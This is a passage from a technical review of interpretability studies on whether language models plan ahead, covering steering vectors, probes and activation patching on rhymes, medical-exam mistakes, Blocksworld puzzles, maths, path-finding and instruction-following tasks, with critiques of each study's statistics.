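To find out when this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check its claims against the texts. Claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA might name a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. False claims did not become rarer with training.

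The researchers also checked whether the descriptions had become a private code between the two parts. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

These checks don't cover claims about plans, which can't be compared with the text. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer "rabbit" from an activation that contains "grab it" and a carrot, even if the original model had not. The verbaliser's initial training may encourage this, because the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would use to predict the text that follows. The steering results are therefore better evidence of a plan than the verbaliser's description.

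### A mistake that 29 forms of steering did not correct

Steering is less successful in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, where Liu (2026) studied mistakes on medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten answers were right and the wrong one was more than 200 tokens long. Almost all wrong answers were that long, so the label mostly applies to mistakes on questions the model usually gets right.

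A linear probe on the activations at the end of each wrong answer distinguished overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy. Liu calls this balanced accuracy in the abstract, but the detailed results show that it is plain accuracy. Always guessing "not overthinking" would have scored 66.7%. The probe correctly classified only 34% of the overthinking cases but 90% of the others, so its balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally, was 62.3%. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

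Liu then tried to prevent the mistakes by adding vectors while the model answered 1,273 new questions. None of the 29 configurations reliably improved accuracy. Vectors matched to the type of mistake lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and a general vector for the difference between right and wrong answers lowered it by 12.1 points. The steering did affect the model, changing 38% to 56% of its answers in the conditions Liu examined more closely. The same code also successfully steered the model's refusals.

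This result is less conclusive than the number of configurations suggests. By Liu's estimate, each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. If the tests were independent, all 29 would miss it about 1 time in 650. But they used the same questions and related vectors, so the true chance is probably higher.

Liu's explanation is that the signal for overthinking overlaps with information the model needs to answer correctly. About 88% of the overthinking vector lay along the general direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Removing the overthinking direction from the stream lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions barely changed it on average.

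Timing may also be part of the problem. Just before the model started its answer, a probe could barely detect overthinking (54.4%, where chance was 50%). The signal therefore appears mostly while the model is writing, and by the end of the answer it may be a consequence of the mistake. If so, steering towards the activations of a correct answer would change an effect of the mistake without correcting its cause.

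Liu did slightly better with a more flexible intervention, a small neural network trained to choose a different change for each activation, as the example with four states would require. It corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, a gain of 2.8 points. The p-value was 0.025, but after so many attempts this is only weak evidence that a better intervention might work.

### Decodable, used and controllable

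Saying that a model "represents" a rhyme can mean different things, and each needs its own test.

- **Decodable:** a probe, lens or similar tool can predict the rhyme from the activations at some place better than it could by guessing.
- **Used:** the model's output depends on the information about the rhyme at that place. Changing this information, and as little else as possible, should change the rhyme.
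- **Controllable by one fixed vector:** adding the same vector there reliably produces the desired rhyme across many prompts.

| Information | Decodable | Used | Controllable by a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme at the newline in Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rhyme at the newline in Qwen3 32B | Yes | Barely, if at all | No |
| Animal at the end of a story prompt | Yes, in some models | Mostly not | Not tested |
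| Plan in the four-state example | Not by a linear probe | Yes | No |
| Overthinking in Llama 3.1 8B | Weakly | Unclear | Not in 29 attempts |

Steering can also control a model's output with information the model was not using. For example, a strong enough vector for "rabbit" may make a model write about rabbits when it had no plan to.

Jacopin's account requires plans that models use but that no fixed vector can control. Of the experiments here, Liu's comes closest to showing such a plan, but it doesn't show that the model uses the signal for overthinking. The harm from removing that direction could come entirely from its overlap with information needed for correct answers. None of the rhymes qualifies either, because a swap along one fixed direction changed the end of the line in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a vector built from two descriptions worked about half the time in Opus 4.6.

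Researchers looking for such a plan in a small model like Gemma 2 2B would first need to find a token after the rhyme-setting word, but well before the rhyme, where replacing the whole vector changes the rhyme. They could then test whether averaged vectors fail at that same token and layer. Jacopin did not find such a token when patching at the newline in Gemma, but the words in the middle of the line have not been tried.

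## Planning in reasoning problems and long answers

Jacopin contrasts facts with rhymes, where the plan is a single word or sound. In reasoning problems, planning usually means choosing a series of actions that leads to a goal, such as deciding the order in which to move blocks. In long answers, it can mean keeping track of the whole text, for example to make sure it reaches 300 words.

Plans for reasoning problems and long answers differ from planned rhymes in ways that affect steering. A rhyme depends mostly on one earlier word, and Ma and Rui could redirect it by patching or steering at that word, whereas a series of moves depends on the whole problem. Many models also write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and they can work out a plan in that text and retrieve it later through attention, so the plan may not exist yet when the trace begins.

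### Renamed blocks

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacked blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "stack" might become "overcome". *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) used it to study QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write long reasoning traces. QwQ solved 96% of ordinary four-block puzzles but only 35% with the "attack" set of names, and its successful traces typically ran to 15,000 tokens or more.

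The researchers made 14 further sets of names and tracked how the model represented each action as the trace went on. At regular intervals, they averaged the activations at recent mentions of an action $a$ over many traces to get $r_a$. They then subtracted the average for all four actions:

$$v_a = r_a - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} r_{a'}.$$

The vector for each action is very similar to a difference-of-means vector. As the traces progressed, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike, while those for different actions moved apart. The change levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, which is typically when QwQ switched from examining single actions to trying to chain them together. QwQ's base model showed similar changes when it processed the same traces, so the changes don't depend on training for reasoning.

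To find out whether the refined vectors help, Kharlapenko and colleagues took them from successful traces at around token 7,000 and added them to early parts of the traces for 100 other puzzles. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, wherever a trace mentioned an action, they mixed the activation $h$ with the vector for that action and restored its original length:

$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v_a, \qquad h \leftarrow h'\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h'\rVert}.$$

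They did the same for the words that describe the state of the blocks, such as "on top of". With the "attack" names, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, or to 44% with vectors averaged over all the sets of names. These figures come from the best of four layers, for the set of names with the largest gain. Over 14 sets of names, the statistically significant average gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. One-sided tests at a few layers gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so even these small gains are uncertain.

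In the controls, random vectors also raised accuracy in early layers, perhaps because they disrupted the misleading everyday meanings of the words. From about layer 30, giving each action the vector for a different action helped about as much as giving it the right one, though this control used fewer sets of names. Mismatched vectors lowered accuracy in the middle layers, so the gain at layer 20 is better evidence that the right vector matters. In another test, subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones.

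These experiments steer the concepts that a plan uses, but not the plan itself. The vector for "pick up" is the same for every puzzle, but each puzzle needs its own series of moves. Averaging over 40 solved puzzles removes most of what was specific to any one solution, and the researchers added the vectors before QwQ usually starts to build a plan. To test whether the plan can be steered, researchers would have to insert activations from a puzzle with a different solution and check whether the model then makes that puzzle's moves.

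### Vectors trained to improve reasoning

A fixed vector can have a much larger effect if researchers train it for the purpose. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, added one vector $s$ to the residual stream at the output of one layer, at every token, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They started from zero and used reinforcement learning to adjust $s$ so that the model solved more maths problems. A difference-of-means vector comes from a simple subtraction, whereas the trained vector comes from a search:

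$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_s(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\,r(q, y)\,\big].$$

Here $q$ is a maths problem, $y$ is an answer sampled from the model with the vector added, and $r$ is the reward for a correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, sampling its words | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Original model, always taking the likeliest word | 24.8% | 21.5% |
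| One trained vector (layer 14 in Qwen, layer 9 in Llama) | 40.0% | 24.7% |
| A trained vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The first row is the fair baseline because the trained models also sampled their words. Over that baseline, one vector recovered almost 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning in both models. But part of that gain comes from making fewer random choices. Without any training, always choosing the most likely word gave about a third of the improvement in Qwen and two thirds in Llama.

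The vector at Qwen's last layer is useful despite containing little. No later layer can process it, so it can only make some words more likely and others less likely. It mainly made the model start its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

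Vectors at earlier layers worked better and did more than change the opening word. The one at Qwen's second-to-last layer acted largely through the final MLP and left the attention patterns mostly unchanged. It made words such as "calculations" more likely relative to "solution", which may have made the model less likely to finish too soon. Each vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the solution to a particular one. The vectors seem to make the model more likely to use a method it already has, and the model then works out the steps as it writes.

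A difference-of-means vector might fail where a better vector would work, so a well-trained vector's failure is stronger evidence that no fixed vector will work there. But a trained vector's success is weaker evidence of how the model normally works, as with Wang and Veitch's optimised edits. Liu's 29 attempts to correct medical answers didn't include a fixed vector trained in this way, so one might still work.

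### How early the answer appears

If a model works out its plan as it writes, its early activations should contain little information about how its reasoning will end. Xu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) on 12 tasks, with Qwen3-32B and a 7B Qwen model that they trained on the tasks. They used small nonlinear probes at each token of the reasoning trace to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the trace.

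In one task, parity, the model has to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The table shows how well the probes predicted the answer after the model had counted each of the last few digits. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Digits still to count | 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The answer therefore appeared only once the count was complete. The model could still have planned to go through the list digit by digit without knowing the result. Both models did little better than chance on parity when they had to answer without a trace, so they had no early answer for a probe to find.

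On questions about general knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, but less accurately than the model answered when it skipped the reasoning trace, and much less accurately than it answered after reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer. The 7B model's top five predictions included the right token more than half the time for the next two positions, but accuracy generally declined after that. The probes could predict the length of the trace only on tasks such as parity, where the trace's length depends on the length of the list.

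The model probably has no answer to a parity problem at the start of the trace, so a failed attempt to steer the answer from there would be little evidence about residual-stream methods. Xu and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their results can't show whether the model relies on the early signals in the easier tasks.

### Paths the model doesn't take

Models can look further ahead when a task requires it. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models of about the size of GPT-2 on two artificial tasks. One was to continue sentences from an invented grammar, and the other was to find a path through a network of numbered points. They compressed the activations from the prompt into a single code $A$, drawn from a fixed list, and the activations behind a later output into another code $B$. They then measured the mutual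 information between the two, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

In the grammar task, information about later outputs fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In the path task, it stayed fairly high along the whole path. On short paths, the prompt activations contained more information about the second of the two intermediate points than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal. But the second point is next to the goal, so it may simply be easier to identify from the list of connections.

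Each network had two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When the model took one correct path, its prompt activations still contained more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. With standard training, the ratio of the two was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. This resembles the couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline. If a model keeps several candidates available, suppressing one may lead it to choose another that the experimenter wasn't looking for. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only information, so they don't know whether the unused path affected the model's choice.

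*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proposes separating three claims that such results can conflate: that the activations contain information about a possible future, that the model is actively working out that future, and that the information influences its choice. Sion tested only the first claim, using Gemma 4 31B. The model had to choose between two starting moves in a small network, and Sion tested whether a probe could identify a later point on the path the model had rejected. The probe succeeded only if it was right on both networks in a matched pair. It did so 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice.

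The first probe worked poorly, often failing to identify points that the prompt stated explicitly. A better probe did well, but only two points were possible at that stage of the paths, so identifying the point on the chosen path was enough to work out the other by elimination. Elimination scored 82%, compared with 69% for the probe. Sion then designed pairs of networks that differed in which of two continuations on the rejected side led to a reward. The probe identified the rewarded continuation 52.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance (p = 0.18), although it scored 75.6% on the corresponding test for the chosen side.

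This doesn't contradict the path-finding result. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their models specifically to find paths and used activations from the whole prompt, whereas Sion mainly examined a general-purpose model's activations at the last token. When Sion changed the order of the rules so that activations at the candidates' names could also reflect the difference between the networks, accuracy rose to 70.3%. As with rhymes, the result depends on which tokens the researcher examines. Sion didn't intervene on the activations either.

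### A decision that forms in the text

Two studies of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, traced planning from the prompt to the action. The model had to move through a grid to a goal, one step at a time, and wrote a reasoning trace before each step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the model's activations to predict its next several moves. The activations contained more information about the longer route before reasoning than after it, when they mostly encoded the next move. The earlier information may not be a plan, because the prompt shows the whole grid and a nonlinear probe might work out part of the route itself.

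In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped a model's reasoning trace at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the trace.

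When the trace also stated a decision explicitly, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The model may have held an unstated decision for a long time. But the text can also make one move the obvious choice before naming it, for example by ruling out the other moves.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's move. When they replaced the trace so far with one from another decision, the move tended to follow the new text. They had much less control over the move when they edited activations that a probe could decode well.

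The two interventions differ greatly in size, so this comparison may not show that residual-stream methods miss the plan. Changing the text changes the vectors at all affected tokens in every layer, while a targeted edit changes far less. The new text may also contain the reasons for the other move. A fairer comparison would keep the original text and replace the activations at every token of the trace, then gradually reduce the number of tokens and layers to find which ones matter.

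### Patching the prompt before the model thinks

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, reported a contrast that seems to support Jacopin's view more directly. Senthil Kumar gave the Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Turning thinking on slightly lowered the overall pass rate, but it changed the result for 10% to 20% of prompts, some for better and some for worse.

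Senthil Kumar grouped the types of instruction partly by the direction of this change.

| Category | Effect of thinking | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Pass rate up 5.3 points | Writing at least 300 words, using the letter "i" fewer than six times, starting a certain paragraph with a given word |
| Precision (9 types) | Pass rate down 8.5 points | Using no commas, writing only in capitals, ending with an exact phrase |

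Another 11 types showed no consistent change. Longer answers explained much of the drop for Precision, since they give a model more chances to make mistakes. "Planning" is also a broad label here, because a model can reach 300 words by continuing to write, without representing any particular later word or step.

The patching experiment used cases where thinking changed a pass into a fail or the reverse, in four models from 1.7B to 14B parameters. For each case, Senthil Kumar saved the prompt activations from the passing run and copied them into the failing run, one layer's attention or MLP output at a time. The model then wrote its whole answer again. At least one patch restored a passing answer in 52% of the 156 Precision cases, but in only 31% of the 59 Planning cases.

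The Planning sample is small, with about 18 restored cases across the four models. If all cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the categories would be about 7 to 36 points. They are probably not independent, since different models may have failed on the same prompts.

Senthil Kumar suggests that thinking helps with Planning instructions partly through work the model does while writing the trace. A patch to the prompt would come too early to supply that work. In the Planning cases, the patched model still had thinking turned off, so it had no trace in which to count words or organise paragraphs. This explanation fits the studies of how reasoning develops, and it could hold even if residual-stream methods can detect plans.

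However, the patches should have done almost nothing in either category. The prompt with thinking off is the prompt with thinking on plus an empty thinking block at the end. The experiment patched only the positions that the two prompts share, and later text can't change the activations there. It therefore replaced those activations with identical ones, apart from small rounding differences.

The restored cases may instead have come from rerunning the models. A tiny rounding difference can change one word of a long answer and then everything after it, or the new runs may have differed from the originals in some other way. Two results support this explanation. Within each model and category, patching attention, MLPs or the whole residual stream gave almost the same success rate. And in cases that at least one patch restored, an average of more than three quarters of the patches worked, which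 would be surprising if particular layers held the missing information.

Rerunning could also explain why Precision cases recovered more often. The failing Precision runs had thinking turned on, so small differences could grow over a long trace, and a single comma could decide the result. The failing Planning runs had no thinking trace. Rerunning the failed prompts without a patch would show how many cases recover anyway.

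A model can write a sensible plan in its trace and still not follow it. In one Planning case, the smallest model had to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. It planned 150 words for each in its trace and ended its answer with "Word count: 300", but the checker counted only 247. Patching in activations from a successful trace could help show where such a plan fails. If this fixed the answer, the problem would lie in what the model had worked out. If it didn't, the model might have a usable plan but fail to carry it out.
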